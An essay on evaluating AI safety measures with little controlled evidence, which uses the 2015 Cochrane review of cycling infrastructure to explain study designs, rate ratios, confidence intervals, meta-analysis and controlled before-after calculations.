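# Judging AI safety measures with few controlled studies: lessons from reviews of cycling infrastructure

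## Controlled studies, systematic reviews and what "insufficient evidence" means

A controlled study of a safety measure compares outcomes with and without the measure. Many safety measures spread widely before anyone carries out such a study. Cities paint cycle lanes, build separate cycle tracks and redesign junctions because they reasonably expect that keeping bicycles away from cars will reduce collisions. *Cycling infrastructure (changes to the road environment) for reducing cycling injuries*, a Cochrane review published in 2015, found 21 controlled studies of such changes, none of them randomised, and could draw no firm conclusions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position. They train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, filter their output and watch for misuse, but they have few controlled studies of how these measures affect harm in the world.

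### AI safety measures and what anyone knows about their effect

An AI safety measure is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A developer may remove dangerous material from a model's training data, train the model on human ratings of its answers, or put a filter between the model and the user. Auditors may examine the developer's procedures. A legislature may require companies to report serious incidents, as California did in SB 53.

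The most complete assessment of these measures is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and more than 100 experts helped prepare. In its second key update, published in November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms", and that effectiveness varies over time and between applications. They attributed this partly to companies building and releasing models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them, while attackers keep changing their methods.

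In the main report, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) named the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They judged it too early to assess in detail any effect of the new laws in the European Union, South Korea and California on actual risk. They also noted that almost all leading models now undergo adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist, while other techniques have hardly reached commercial products. Wide adoption therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured the benefit. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do.

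Developers publish some measurements, such as how often prompt injection attacks succeed. These attacks use specially written input to get around a model's safeguards. According to the November update by Bengio and colleagues, the success rate had been falling, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. This is a useful test result, but nobody can calculate from it how many people such attacks injure or defraud, or how many more they would have harmed if developers had done nothing.

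### An example: replying to a user in distress

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot, and a small share of its users write messages that show signs of suicidal distress. The chatbot has been answering these messages with a fixed text that gives a helpline number and closes the subject. The company changes the chatbot so that it responds to what the person wrote, asks about immediate danger, gives the number of a local crisis line, suggests contacting someone the person trusts, and continues the conversation.

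The change could do harm even though every part of it sounds sensible, because someone who would have rung the helpline might keep typing instead. The outcomes that matter are suicide attempts and deaths, which the company cannot observe.

Suppose the company could somehow learn of them, and that 40 users attempted suicide in the three months before the change and 30 in the three months after. To know whether the new reply prevented ten attempts, the company would need the number that would have occurred in the later three months under the old reply. Researchers call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it, since each user in those months got the new reply. The fall might have come from the season, a drop in the number of users, or a rival product that drew young people away. A city that opens a cycle lane and sees fewer collisions the next year has the same difficulty, since it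 may have rained more and fewer people may have cycled.

A control group is a set of people or places that did not get the measure, observed over the same period to estimate what would have happened without it. If the company had kept the old reply in some countries, and attempts there had fallen from 40 to 31, nearly all of the fall elsewhere would probably have happened without the new reply.

The stand-in is reliable only to the extent that the groups are alike. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something other than the measure differs between the groups or periods and also affects the outcome. Councils choose where to put cycle lanes, and they may favour streets with many cyclists or a bad safety record. The company may launch its new reply first in countries where crisis lines are well staffed. Researchers can adjust only for differences that they know about and have measured.

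Random assignment deals with unmeasured differences too. If a random number decides which users get the new reply, no feature of the users can influence the choice. Any characteristic, measured or not, should be about equally common in both groups, provided the groups are large enough.

### The main study designs

Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs can be considered for inclusion in an EPOC review* (2017) gives working definitions of the relevant study designs. EPOC is a Cochrane group concerned with changes to health services, where researchers often cannot run an ideal experiment.

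In a randomised trial, investigators use chance to decide who or what receives the measure. The chatbot company could randomise individual accounts. A city cannot give a cycle lane to only half the cyclists on a street, so it would have to randomise whole streets or districts, which makes a cluster-randomised trial. People within a cluster tend to resemble one another, so such a trial needs more participants than one that randomises individuals, and if there are only a few clusters, the two groups may still differ by chance. If the investigators assign the measure by some other rule, such as odd and even account numbers, the trial is non-randomised and has a greater risk of bias.

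A controlled before-after study compares the change at places given a measure with the change over the same period at places without it. The investigators do not choose which places get the measure; a council or company has usually done so for its own reasons. Cochrane EPOC rates the risk of bias in these studies as high because the groups may differ in some unidentified way that affects how their outcomes change. It also recommends at least two sites in each group. With only one street in each, investigators cannot separate the effect of the measure from the effect of anything else peculiar to either street.

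An interrupted time series needs no control group. Researchers collect many data points before and after a measure starts, and check whether the level or slope departs from the earlier trend. EPOC requires a clear starting date and at least three data points on each side of it. The design cannot separate the measure's effect from the effect of anything else that happened around that date.

The comparison of 40 attempts with 30 is an uncontrolled before-after study, which is not one of these designs. EPOC strongly discourages reviewers from including such studies, because it is difficult or impossible to tell from them what caused a change.

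*Heterogeneity in application design and analysis characteristics* examined 21 controlled before-after studies and 16 interrupted time series from Cochrane reviews. It found that the reviews used both terms inconsistently and that many of the studies did not meet Cochrane's own definition or minimum criteria. Checking what the researchers compared is therefore more reliable than trusting the name of the design.

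### Rates, ratios and intervals

Suppose that a street had 10 cycle collisions in the year before a lane opened and 12 in the year after. That looks like failure. But suppose also that people cycled 1 million kilometres on it in the earlier year and 2 million in the later one. Distance cycled is a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. Dividing collisions by exposure gives a rate, and dividing one rate by the other gives the rate ratio:

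rate ratio = (12 ÷ 2 million km) ÷ (10 ÷ 1 million km) = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

A rate ratio below 1 means the rate of harm is lower with the measure, so a ratio of 0.6 means it is 40% lower. Collisions per kilometre cycled fell, even though the total number of collisions on the street rose.

Choosing a measure of exposure can be difficult because the safety measure may affect it. The chatbot's new reply is meant to keep people talking, so it may change the number of conversations in which a user shows signs of distress. If exposure is measured by counting those conversations, the rate of attempts may change even if the reply prevents none. Counting users who ever showed such signs would be safer, as long as the company recognises them in the same way under both replies.

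Small counts also vary by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* explains this in everyday terms as being 95% confident that the true effect lies between the two limits. Strictly, the 95% describes the method. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

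For two independent counts of events, *a* and *b*, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the rate ratio is approximately √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). The limits of the 95% confidence interval are the rate ratio divided and multiplied by e raised to the power of 1.96 times that standard error. With 12 and 10 collisions, the standard error is 0.43, the factor is about 2.3, and the interval around 0.6 runs from 0.26 to 1.39. The lane may have cut the collision rate by about three quarters or raised it by more than a third.

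The formula for the standard error uses only the number of harmful events, so 22 suicide attempts in ten million conversations give about as wide a confidence interval as 22 collisions on one street.

The confidence interval also reflects only random error. In an earlier edition of its handbook, Cochrane distinguished imprecision, which makes the results of repeated studies vary around the right answer, from bias, which makes them wrong on average. More data narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias, so a company with millions of users can get a very narrow interval around a badly confounded estimate.

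### What a systematic review adds

A single study rarely settles a question, so researchers review many studies together. In an ordinary literature review, an expert reads widely and reports what seems important. The review may be excellent, but readers can't tell which studies the expert missed or set aside, or whether a different expert would have chosen differently.

A systematic review finds, appraises and, where possible, combines all the studies on a question, using a method fixed in advance. Before they begin, the reviewers write a protocol that states the question, the population, the measure, what it will be compared with, the outcomes and the kinds of study they will accept. According to *Chapter 3* (2024) of Cochrane's current handbook, setting these criteria in advance is one of the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one. Reviewers who have already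 seen the results can find a plausible reason to exclude almost any study. A protocol makes that harder and lets others see when it has happened.

Cochrane is the largest organisation doing this work. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter I* of the same handbook, describe it as a non-profit network, founded in 1993, with about 11,000 members and a policy of avoiding commercial sponsorship. Its reviews of treatments and other measures rely mainly on randomised trials, but they include non-randomised studies where trials are unlikely to exist, as with rare side effects or large public health programmes. The cycling review falls under that exception, and reviews of AI safety measures often would too.

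A full Cochrane review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, by which time a chatbot's developer may have replaced the model several times. For the *International AI Safety Report*, a large team drafts a synthesis, and outside experts and government nominees comment on it. This makes the report quicker to produce and much broader than a Cochrane review, but it also relies more on the writers' judgement, including when they decide that evidence on a measure is thin.

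### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

A hurried summary would use the phrase "no significant effect" for very different results. In a hypothetical example, one study of a safety measure finds a rate ratio of 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.60, and another finds a rate ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.03. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, so by the usual convention neither result is statistically significant.

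| Rate ratio | 95% interval | Effects compatible with the data | Events needed, roughly, with equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 to 1.60 | From 70% less harm to 60% more | 9 with the measure, 13 without |
| 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 | From 3% less harm to 3% more | 8,500 in each group |

The result of 0.70 leaves open whether the measure prevents most of the harm or adds a good deal to it, because 22 events are too few to show which. Altman and Bland (1995) warned against misreading non-significant findings of this kind in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, and Cochrane says in its guidance *Interpreting statistical significance* that it is wrong to claim that such a wide interval shows "no effect". The chatbot company would be just as wrong to announce that its new reply reduces suicide attempts by 30%.

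The result of 1.00 is as close to evidence of absence as statistics can come. If the study was free of serious bias, the measure makes almost no difference to the average rate of harm among the people studied. Martin Burton writes on the Cochrane UK blog that when a large body of evidence shows no detectable difference, one can conclude that a treatment practically speaking does not work, because any effect is trivially small. Whether an effect is trivial depends on the stakes, though. Three per cent of 8,500 suicide attempts is about 250, and few people would call that trivial.

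"Insufficient evidence" in a review therefore means that the research has not settled whether the measure works. The remedy depends on what is missing. Narrowing an interval of 0.30 to 1.60 requires more events, from longer studies or more places. A comparison between countries with good and bad crisis services needs a better control group, because more of the same data would leave that difference in place. If the company has only counted how often the chatbot gives the approved reply in a test, repeating the test will not produce an estimate of the effect on suicide attempts.

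## The 2015 Cochrane review of cycling infrastructure

In *Cycling infrastructure for reducing cycling injuries in cyclists*, Mulvaney, Smith and colleagues (2015) set out to tell transport planners which changes to roads make cycling safer. Governments were promoting cycling as exercise, and England had recorded 109 cyclist deaths and 3,143 serious injuries in 2013. Cochrane had already reviewed cycle helmets and ways to make cyclists more visible, but not cycling infrastructure.

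The reviewers defined infrastructure broadly. A cycle lane is a part of the carriageway reserved for cyclists, usually marked by a white line along its edge. A cycle track runs beside the road behind a kerb or a row of bollards, and a cycle path is separate from the road. The reviewers also included signed routes along quieter streets, 20 mph zones, junction designs and advanced stop lines, which let cyclists wait ahead of cars at a red light.

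### From 9,112 records to 21 studies

The reviewers searched medical and transport databases, websites and conference proceedings up to March 2015, in any language. They also emailed four British networks with nearly 2,000 members to ask about unpublished work. This produced 9,112 records, or 7,136 without duplicates. Two reviewers independently read the titles and abstracts, and the team discarded 6,793. They sought the full text of the other 343 papers and excluded 302. The remaining 41 papers described 21 studies.

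The reviewers excluded 302 papers, 162 of them for their study design. Another 73 did not concern cycling infrastructure, 33 reported no relevant outcome, 28 gave too little information and six were duplicates. The reviewers recorded only the first reason that applied, and they checked design before outcomes, so some of the 162 may also have lacked usable injury data.

The review accepted only randomised trials, controlled before-after studies and interrupted time series with a control group. It excluded surveys of cyclists and one-off comparisons of streets. Its introduction cites a 2011 study by Lusk as a sign that infrastructure may reduce injuries, but the review later lists that study among the papers with an ineligible design.

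None of the 21 studies was a randomised trial. Twenty were controlled before-after studies, and the other was a controlled interrupted time series of 20 mph zones in London. The reviewers had predicted in their protocol, *The effectiveness of cycling-specific transport infrastructure*, that most studies would be non-randomised. Nine of the studies came from the UK and the rest from the United States, Denmark, Sweden, New Zealand, Belgium and the Netherlands. Only eight had appeared in journals. Reports and conference papers are harder to find, and the reviewers accept that they may have missed some.

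Two of the 20 studies that the review counted as controlled had no usable control data. Allen's 2005 study of advanced stop lines in London compared casualties before and after at five sites. Casualties rose at two, fell at two and did not change at one, but the study gave no before-and-after figures for its control sites. Mountain's 2005 study of speed cameras and road engineering collected no data from control sites, and it left out a site where the scheme had failed to reduce collisions. Both are uncontrolled before-after comparisons, which Cochrane EPOC strongly discourages reviewers from including. Including them was generous, given that the review excluded 162 papers because of their design. Neither study contributed to a pooled result, so excluding them would not change the main numbers.

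### No data on the main outcome

The reviewers' primary outcome was injuries that cyclists reported or that needed medical attention. None of the 21 studies reported this outcome. Fourteen used police records of collisions, which two Swedish studies supplemented with hospital records. The others gave figures for "cycle accidents" or similar events without clearly defining them. The reviewers therefore used collisions, their secondary outcome.

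The protocol cites estimates that two thirds of collisions between cycles and motor vehicles are not reported to the police, and that half of these unreported collisions cause an injury. *The impact of transportation infrastructure on bicycling injuries and crashes* (Reynolds, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes a survey of North American cyclists in which 38% of crashes were reported to the police, although 57% required medical attention.

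If police miss the same share of collisions everywhere and in every period, the rate ratio will still be about right, with a wider confidence interval. But police are less likely to hear of a collision that involves no motor vehicle. If a cycle track prevented some collisions with cars but caused some falls against its kerb, police records would mainly show the drop in collisions. None of the studies had data on cyclists who fell because of an obstruction in the road.

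Police records at least count real collisions, but a review of AI safety measures with the same aim would probably have to use an outcome much further from harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in a test.

### The pooled results for lanes and routes

For each study, the reviewers divided the change in collisions where the measure was introduced by the change in the comparison area. They pooled these ratios only when at least three studies covered the same measure and outcome. That left two groups: cycle lanes, and cycle routes and networks.

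The pooled rate ratio for cycle lanes was 1.21 (0.70 to 2.08), which is compatible with anything from 30% fewer collisions to about twice as many. It combines rate ratios of 2.47 in New York; 1.11 in Madison, Wisconsin; and 0.76 in Christchurch, New Zealand, all with intervals that include 1. A fourth study reported only an interval, from an 89% decrease to a 123% increase.

None of this accounts for how many people were cycling, and the New York researchers had no before-and-after counts to adjust for it. In Christchurch, collisions per kilometre cycled fell by 43% on the streets with lanes and by 25% on the comparison streets.

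A cycle route can include quiet streets, separate paths and special crossings. The reviewers pooled four studies of routes and networks. Three covered Seattle, Portsmouth and Peterborough, and the fourth covered six British towns and cities. The rate ratio was 0.68 (0.31 to 1.47). When the reviewers adjusted for cycle flow, the number of cyclists passing a given point, it was 0.40 (0.15 to 1.05). But the Portsmouth study lacked the necessary counts, and the six-place study had them for only three places. The two figures therefore come from different data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the adjustment.

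| Cycle routes and networks | Not adjusted for cycle flow | Adjusted for cycle flow |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.04 (0.005 to 0.31) | 0.03 (0.004 to 0.24) |
| British towns and cities | 1.09 (0.96 to 1.24), six places | 0.60 (0.49 to 0.74), three places |
| Portsmouth | 0.84 (0.28 to 2.51) | No usable counts |
| Peterborough | 0.82 (0.36 to 1.89) | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.54) |
| All studies, as pooled in the review | 0.68 (0.31 to 1.47) | 0.40 (0.15 to 1.05) |
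| The same calculation without Seattle | 1.08 (0.95 to 1.22) | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.74) |

The reviewers reported an I² of 75% for the adjusted result. I² estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond what chance would produce. It starts from a quantity called Q, which adds up the squared distance of each study's result from the average, divided by that study's variance. If three studies differ only by chance, Q should be about 2, one less than the number of studies. Here it was 8.00:

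I² = (8.00 − 2) ÷ 8.00 = 75%

So something else must explain about three quarters of the variation. Mulvaney and colleagues pointed to differences between American and British roads, the shorter follow-up in Seattle, and doubt about the source of Seattle's collision data.

Seattle is the outlier in the table. The British results, at 0.60 and 0.67, agree closely, while Seattle's ratio of 0.03 would mean that its bikeway prevented 97% of collisions. The Seattle study covered the ten months before the bikeway opened and the ten months after. Its standard error is 1.07 on the logarithmic scale, about what one would expect if one of the counts in the comparison were a single collision. That was almost certainly the count on the bikeway after it opened.

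Such a small study can still have a large influence because of the way the reviewers pooled the results. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from place to place. The method estimates the variance of those true effects, written τ², and gives each study a weight of

1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

If τ² were zero, the study of British towns and cities would have about 100 times the weight of the Seattle study, because its estimate is much more precise. But Seattle's extreme result raises τ² to 0.49, which greatly reduces the effect of precision on the weights. The British study gets 49% of the weight and the Seattle study 15%.

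Without Seattle, the adjusted ratio is 0.61 (0.49 to 0.74), a statistically significant reduction of 39%. Adding Seattle, which has by far the most favourable result, lowers the ratio to 0.40 but widens the interval to include 1. The reviewers then reported "no difference in collisions". The review includes no analysis without Seattle.

It would be wrong to take 0.61 as the true effect. The interval around it treats the cycle counts as exact and makes no allowance for bias. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for cycle flow. In the three British places, flow rose by 18% on the routes and fell by 42% off them, which roughly halves the ratio. Without any adjustment, and without Seattle, the pooled ratio is 1.08. A few cycle counts from the 1970s and 1980s therefore determine whether these routes look useless or very effective.

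The reviewers left one other study, of a large cycle network in Delft, out of the pooled analysis. Collisions fell from 39 to 27 in the area with the network and from 19 to 18 in the comparison area. That gives a rate ratio of 0.73, with an interval from about 0.33 to 1.64.

Reviewers who pool studies of AI safety measures will probably run into the same problem as with Seattle, because serious harms are rare and many studies would record only a few. They could detect it in minutes by recalculating the result with each study left out in turn.

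### Speed limits and roundabouts

Mulvaney and colleagues had too few comparable studies of the other kinds of infrastructure to pool the results, so they described them one by one. Some of the studies were very small. One study of coloured cycle crossings in Lund, Sweden, recorded three collisions before the change and four after it, with none at the unchanged junctions. A Danish study of cycle tracks found 21% more injury collisions, but the increase was not statistically significant.

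The evidence on 20 mph zones was more encouraging. The controlled time series in London found 17% fewer cyclist casualties inside the zones, and an earlier London study found a reduction of between 21% and 33%. The two studies covered some of the same zones, so they are not fully independent. Neither counted cyclists, so casualties may have fallen because fewer people were cycling there.

The review's clearest finding is that converting junctions to roundabouts can harm cyclists. Daniels and colleagues studied 90 junctions in Flanders, Belgium, before and after conversion, and compared them with nearby junctions that were not converted. They calculated an odds ratio in much the same way as the review calculated its rate ratios. It was 1.27 (1.00 to 1.61) across all designs, and 1.93 (1.38 to 2.69) where a cycle lane ran around the edge of the roundabout, next to the circulating cars. A physical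 barrier beside the lane did not help; the ratio was 2.06 with a barrier and 1.85 with only a painted line. The other designs, including separate cycle paths, showed no statistically significant change.

A 2013 Danish study by Jensen found effects in the same direction. Collisions involving cyclists rose by 65% overall after junctions became roundabouts. They rose by 113% where there was a cycle lane and cyclists had priority, and by 246% where that lane was also coloured. Collisions fell by 81% at roundabouts with a separate path where cyclists had to give way. Across all the roundabouts, deaths fell by 49% and slight injuries rose by 80%.

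Reynolds and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 181 junctions, which the Cochrane reviewers excluded because of its design. The study counted cyclists and moped riders together and found fewer injuries after conversion to every type of roundabout: 90% fewer with cycle tracks, 41% fewer with no special provision and 25% fewer with cycle lanes. The Dutch findings conflict with the Belgian and Danish ones on whether roundabouts are dangerous for cyclists, but in all three countries roundabouts with cycle lanes had worse results than those with separate tracks or paths.

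That ranking is more trustworthy than the estimated overall effect of roundabouts, because a general fall in cycling or a change in police reporting would affect all the designs alike and so distort comparisons between them less. The ranking could still be misleading, since engineers may have chosen different designs for different kinds of junction, and neither the Belgian nor the Danish study had cycle counts. Reynolds and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that drivers entering a junction look for cars and fail to notice cyclists.

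A single average for "roundabouts" would have hidden these differences. Labels such as "output filter" and "safety training" are at least as broad, so reviewers who pooled AI safety measures under them could combine a design that prevents harm with one that causes it.

### How well the studies ruled out other causes

Mulvaney and colleagues judged the comparison areas poorly matched to the treated areas in 13 of the 21 studies, well matched in six and unclear in two. Researchers most often compared the treated streets with the rest of the city. Sometimes the reviewers could not tell whether the city's figures included the treated streets. If they did, part of the control group had received the measure. The chatbot company in the earlier example would make this mistake if it compared suicide attempts in one country with a worldwide total that included that country.

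Eighteen studies did not consider confounding differences between the areas. Thirteen measured cycle flow, but only four used it to adjust their collision rates. Three studies followed up for less than a year, too short to cover every season. However, 19 studies used records that outside organisations had collected routinely, so the researchers had little opportunity to bias the collision counts towards the improvement they hoped to see.

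Many of the studies were also old. The reviewers say that 11 were published before 2004, although by the dates in their list there were 12. Traffic has changed since then, and some of the designs may not meet current standards.

The reviewers rated only the evidence on cycle routes and networks with GRADE, a system that grades certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. They started at "low" and went down one level to "very low" because of serious risk of bias and disagreement between studies (I² was 71% for the unadjusted result). They did not mention the width of the interval, though a range from 0.31 to 1.47 seems reason enough to lower the rating. Under the GRADE definitions in the review, "very low" means that the reviewers are very uncertain about the estimate, not that they think the effect is small.

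The table with this grade appears to contain an error. It lists the collision rate as 0.024 per 100 cyclists a year without a cycle route and "0.016 lower" with one. But 0.024 × 0.68 is 0.016, so 0.016 must be the rate with a route, and the reduction is 0.008.

### What the reviewers told planners

Most planners will read the plain-language summary rather than more than 100 pages of analysis. In it, Cochrane says that cycle routes and networks "do not seem to reduce the risk of collision". Yet the unadjusted interval runs from 69% fewer collisions to 47% more, and the adjusted one from 85% fewer to 5% more. Both central estimates are reductions, and the full text states that the adjusted collision rates decreased. The summary's wording is very close to the claim of "no effect" that Cochrane's own guidance warns against.

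The summary is also misleading about roundabouts. It says that "some designs of roundabouts" may reduce the risk of collision but leaves out the design that nearly doubled that risk. A planner would have to read at least the scientific abstract to learn of the danger.

The conclusions are more careful. Mulvaney and colleagues called it "inappropriate and premature" to advise against cycling infrastructure because evidence was lacking, and they declined to recommend any particular type. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but it is hard to reconcile with the plain-language sentence. Good evidence that cycle routes do not reduce collisions would give a city a reason to stop building them for safety.

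The reviewers also suggested that infrastructure alone may not be the best way to reduce collisions, because it may attract inexperienced cyclists who then ride on other roads. This worry is sensible, but none of the pooled results tests it.

### Why earlier reviews were more positive

Six years earlier, Reynolds and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion from 23 papers. They wrote that marked cycle lanes and signed routes reduce crash or injury rates by about half. Five studies supported this for lanes. In four, researchers surveyed cyclists and compared the risk on different kinds of road. One of these, from 1975, found 58 crashes per million miles on cycle routes and lanes, compared with 114 on major streets. In the fifth, researchers compared police-recorded collisions on streets with and without lanes in Davis, California.

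None of the five studies compared the same streets before and after a lane opened. Cyclists who choose cycle lanes may be more cautious than those who ride in heavy traffic, and cities may put lanes on streets that were already safer. Reynolds and colleagues found only one before-after study of lanes, the one in Madison that the Cochrane reviewers also used. Collisions there increased in the first year, with no lasting effect.

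Halving the rate would give a ratio of 0.5, which is outside the Cochrane interval for lanes (0.70 to 2.08). But both reviews could be right, because they measured different things. Most of the surveys compared crashes with distance cycled, while the Cochrane result doesn't account for the amount of cycling. A lane that attracts many new cyclists could therefore have fewer crashes per kilometre cycled but more crashes in total.

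Mulvaney and colleagues gave most attention to a disagreement with Elvik's 2009 meta-analyses of road safety measures, which accepted studies without a control group.

| Measure | Elvik (2009) | Mulvaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle lanes | Fewer cycle accidents, especially at junctions | 1.21 (0.70 to 2.08) |
| Cycle tracks | More accidents, not statistically significant | Possibly more collisions |
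| Tracks shared with pedestrians | No change | No change |
| Advanced stop lines | Fewer accidents, not statistically significant | No evidence either way |
| Coloured cycle lanes at junctions | Fewer accidents, statistically significant | One study with seven collisions at treated sites |

The Cochrane review and Elvik's analysis conflict less than the Cochrane reviewers suggest. The reviewers say they agreed with Elvik about shared tracks and about cycle paths that continue along a junction, and disagreed about everything else in the comparison. But the results of both reviews lean towards more collisions on cycle tracks. For cycle lanes, the Cochrane interval includes reductions of up to 30%, so it is compatible with any smaller benefit in Elvik's analysis. For coloured lanes, the Cochrane reviewers had almost no evidence to compare with Elvik's result.

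Including uncontrolled studies probably made some measures look better than they were. Authorities often act where there have recently been many collisions, and the number tends to return to normal whether or not anyone changes the road. But looser criteria do not always favour infrastructure. *Bicycle Tracks and Lanes*, a Danish before-after study, cites three studies in which collisions increased after cities marked cycle lanes, as well as a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which cycle tracks reduced crashes by 4%. Findings on lanes have varied with the studies selected, and choosing the review with the preferred conclusion does not resolve the disagreement.

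The Cochrane reviewers concede that their method, which Cochrane developed for medicine, may not be the best one for transport. They also judged the quality of the studies with criteria adapted from those for randomised trials. A drug is much the same in every trial, but cycle lanes differ in width, in whether they run past parked cars, and in whether they stop just before the junction, where most of the danger is. Medical reviewers who apply strict rules on study design can usually still find some good trials. This review found only three studies of cycle lanes, which disagreed with one another, and four of cycle routes. The result of one of the route studies appears to depend on a single collision.

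Even so, the rules were useful. Because the reviewers didn't count surveys as evidence of cause and effect, it was obvious how little research had compared changes in collisions with changes elsewhere. They could have kept that distinction and also described the excluded studies in a separate section, so that planners could see what the weaker evidence suggested. Strict criteria might leave no studies of AI safety measures at all, and a review without such a section would then be of little use to anyone who has to make a decision.

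### Whether anyone has updated the review

According to the protocol, Cochrane expects authors to update their reviews every two years. In August 2026, Cochrane's page for this review still showed the 2015 version, based on a search from March 2015.

Others have continued the work under different rules. *Cycling and Walking Safety* (Phillips, Mohammed and colleagues, 2018) is a rapid evidence assessment produced for the UK Department for Transport. A rapid assessment takes less time than a full systematic review and does not formally replace one. Høye and Elvik (2019) also wrote a report for the Norwegian road safety handbook.

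Aldred, Kapousizis and Goodman (2021), in *Association of Infrastructure and Route Environment Factors with Cycling Injury Risk*, compared the places where British commuters were injured with other points on modelled cycling routes. The odds of injury were twice as high on main roads as on residential roads. Unlike most of the 21 studies in the Cochrane review, this study controls for exposure, but it has no before period, so an update under the review's 2015 rules would have to exclude it.

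## Before-after comparisons with a control area

Most of the evidence in the Cochrane review came from controlled before-after studies. The design takes little work because police already keep collision records and researchers don't need any say in where the city builds. An AI company could use it whenever a safety measure reaches some users before others.

### The calculation from four counts

Mulvaney and colleagues worked out the effect of each measure from four numbers:

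rate ratio = (collisions after ÷ collisions before, in the treated area) ÷ (collisions after ÷ collisions before, in the control area)

For the Delft cycle network, with 39 and 27 collisions in the treated area and 19 and 18 in the control area, this gives:

rate ratio = (27 ÷ 39) ÷ (18 ÷ 19) = 0.69 ÷ 0.95 = 0.73

If collisions in the treated area had changed in the same proportion as in the control area, there would have been about 37 in the later period (39 × 18 ÷ 19). There were 27, which is 27% fewer.

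The confidence interval comes from the same four counts. If collisions happen independently of one another, the count for a period varies with a variance about equal to its average, a pattern that statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The variance of the logarithm of the count is then roughly one divided by the count, and the four variances add up:

standard error = √(1/39 + 1/27 + 1/19 + 1/18) = 0.41

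The 95% interval around 0.73 therefore runs from 0.33 to 1.64. The network may have reduced collisions by as much as two thirds or increased them by almost as much. For a ratio of 0.73 to be statistically significant, Delft would have needed nearly seven times as many collisions in each of the four counts.

Adding a control area removes the effect of trends that both areas share, but it also widens the interval, because the control area's counts have random error of their own. The treated area alone gives a ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.13. A larger control area adds less random error. The Delft study also covered three other districts, where collisions went from 103 to 100. Adding them to the control area gives a ratio of 0.72 and an interval from 0.41 to 1.24. Even an enormous control area could not narrow the interval much further, since most of the remaining error comes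 from the 39 and 27 collisions in the treated area.

### Whether both areas would have changed alike

The calculation assumes that, without the measure, collisions in both areas would have changed by the same proportion. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The areas don't have to be equally dangerous. A hilly district may always have more collisions than a flat one, but the hills don't change, so the difference cancels out when researchers compare each district with its own past. The assumption fails if something else affects collisions in only one area, such as long roadworks or a new school. It can also fail if a council chooses streets for the measure because they have just had an unusually bad year.

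The formula assumes that, without the measure, collisions in the treated area would have changed by the same proportion as in the control area. Researchers could instead assume that they would have changed by the same number. Suppose that collisions in the control area fall from 20 to 10, and that the treated area started with 40. The formula predicts 20 collisions in the treated area without the measure, while the alternative predicts 30. If the treated area then records 25, the measure looks harmful under the first assumption and helpful under the second. Researchers should therefore choose the method before they see the results.

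Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in the treated area without the measure, but they can check whether the two areas had similar trends before it was introduced. In a hypothetical example, a street has 50, 45 and 40 collisions in the three years before a cycle lane opens and 36 in the year after, while the control street has 50 every year. Comparing only the years immediately before and after the opening gives a rate ratio of 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.90 and 0.89 for the two earlier pairs of years, when there was no lane. Collisions on the street were already falling by about a tenth a year, and the lane appears not to have changed that trend.

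*Streetscape perception conditions the causal impacts of low-stress bicycle infrastructure*, a study of New York, includes a check of this kind. It compared bike-share trips on routes that gained cycle lanes at different times with trips on matched routes. It found no statistically significant difference before the lanes opened, and a rise in trips of about 12% afterwards.

The check works well for trips because there are many of them. With as few collisions as in Delft, a ratio for two earlier periods would have an interval nearly as wide as the one for the network itself, so the trends could differ considerably without anyone noticing. Matching trends in the past also don't rule out a new event, such as a police campaign against speeding that starts on the treated streets in the week the lanes open.

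### Allowing for the number of cyclists

If researchers have counted cyclists in both areas, they can allow for changes in exposure by multiplying the rate ratio by

(cyclists after ÷ cyclists before, in the control area) ÷ (cyclists after ÷ cyclists before, in the treated area)

The three British places with usable counts were Kempston, Nottingham and Stockton, in a 1993 study by Harland. The number of cyclists rose by 18.2% on the routes and fell by 42.1% off them:

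0.579 ÷ 1.182 = 0.49

Mulvaney and colleagues calculated their adjusted ratio of 0.60 this way, so the ratio before adjustment must have been about 1.23. Adjusting for cycle counts changed a 23% increase in collisions on the routes, relative to the other roads, into a 40% reduction. In Delft, the adjustment only moves the ratio from 0.73 to 0.69, because the treated area had 20% of the cycle traffic in the five districts both before and after, while the control area's share fell from 18% to 17%.

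A correction as large as Harland's deserves suspicion. Researchers usually count cyclists at a few points on a few days, and a wet week can distort the result. The formula also assumes that collisions rise in proportion to cycling. Peter Jacobsen's *Safety in Numbers* (2003) found that when cycling doubles, the risk to each cyclist tends to fall by about a third. Other researchers dispute whether the increase in cycling causes the drop in risk. But if Jacobsen's relationship held in Harland's three towns, the correct multiplier would be about 0.74 instead of 0.49, the adjusted ratio would be 0.91, and most of the routes' apparent benefit would disappear.

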